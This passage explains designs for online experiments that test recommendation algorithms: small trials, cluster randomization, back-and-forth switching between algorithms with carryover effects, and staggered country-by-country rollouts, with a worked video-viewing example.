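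Small trials can also miss changes that happen only at scale. *Algorithm Adaptation Bias in Recommendation System Online Experiments* (2025) describes how a good algorithm can look weak when few people have it, because posts don't go viral, creators have no reason to adapt, and the algorithm doesn't collect enough data. A larger trial helps with all three, but it exposes more people to an algorithm whose effects the company doesn't yet know.

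Using clusters makes the estimate less precise. If people in the same cluster behave identically, 10,000 users in 100 clusters provide only as much information as 100 independent users, and the statistical error is about ten times larger than with 10,000 independent users. Such a test could easily miss an effect the size of the one on X. *Choosing Online Experiment Designs under Interference in Ads, Recommendations, and Member-Experience Systems* (2026) compares several designs and finds that the best choice depends on how the interference arises.

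A company can also switch all its users back and forth between the two algorithms, for instance every month, instead of splitting them into groups. All users then have the same algorithm at any moment, so one group can't influence another. But what people and algorithms learn in one month carries over into the next. In the video example, if half of the learning survives a month of the old algorithm, users watch 16 new videos in the new algorithm's months and 12 in the old one's, and the measured effect is 4 instead of 6. If all of it survives, the measured effect falls to 2. As in repeated games, longer periods help only if the effects of earlier ones fade.

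A platform can avoid this problem by introducing an algorithm to groups of users at different dates and never withdrawing it. For example, it could introduce the algorithm in some countries in January and in others in July, and compare the two groups in June. Users in the first group would have had time to adapt, while those in the second would show what people do without the algorithm, apart from any effects that spread across borders. This works only until the last group gets the algorithm, because there is then nobody left to compare with.
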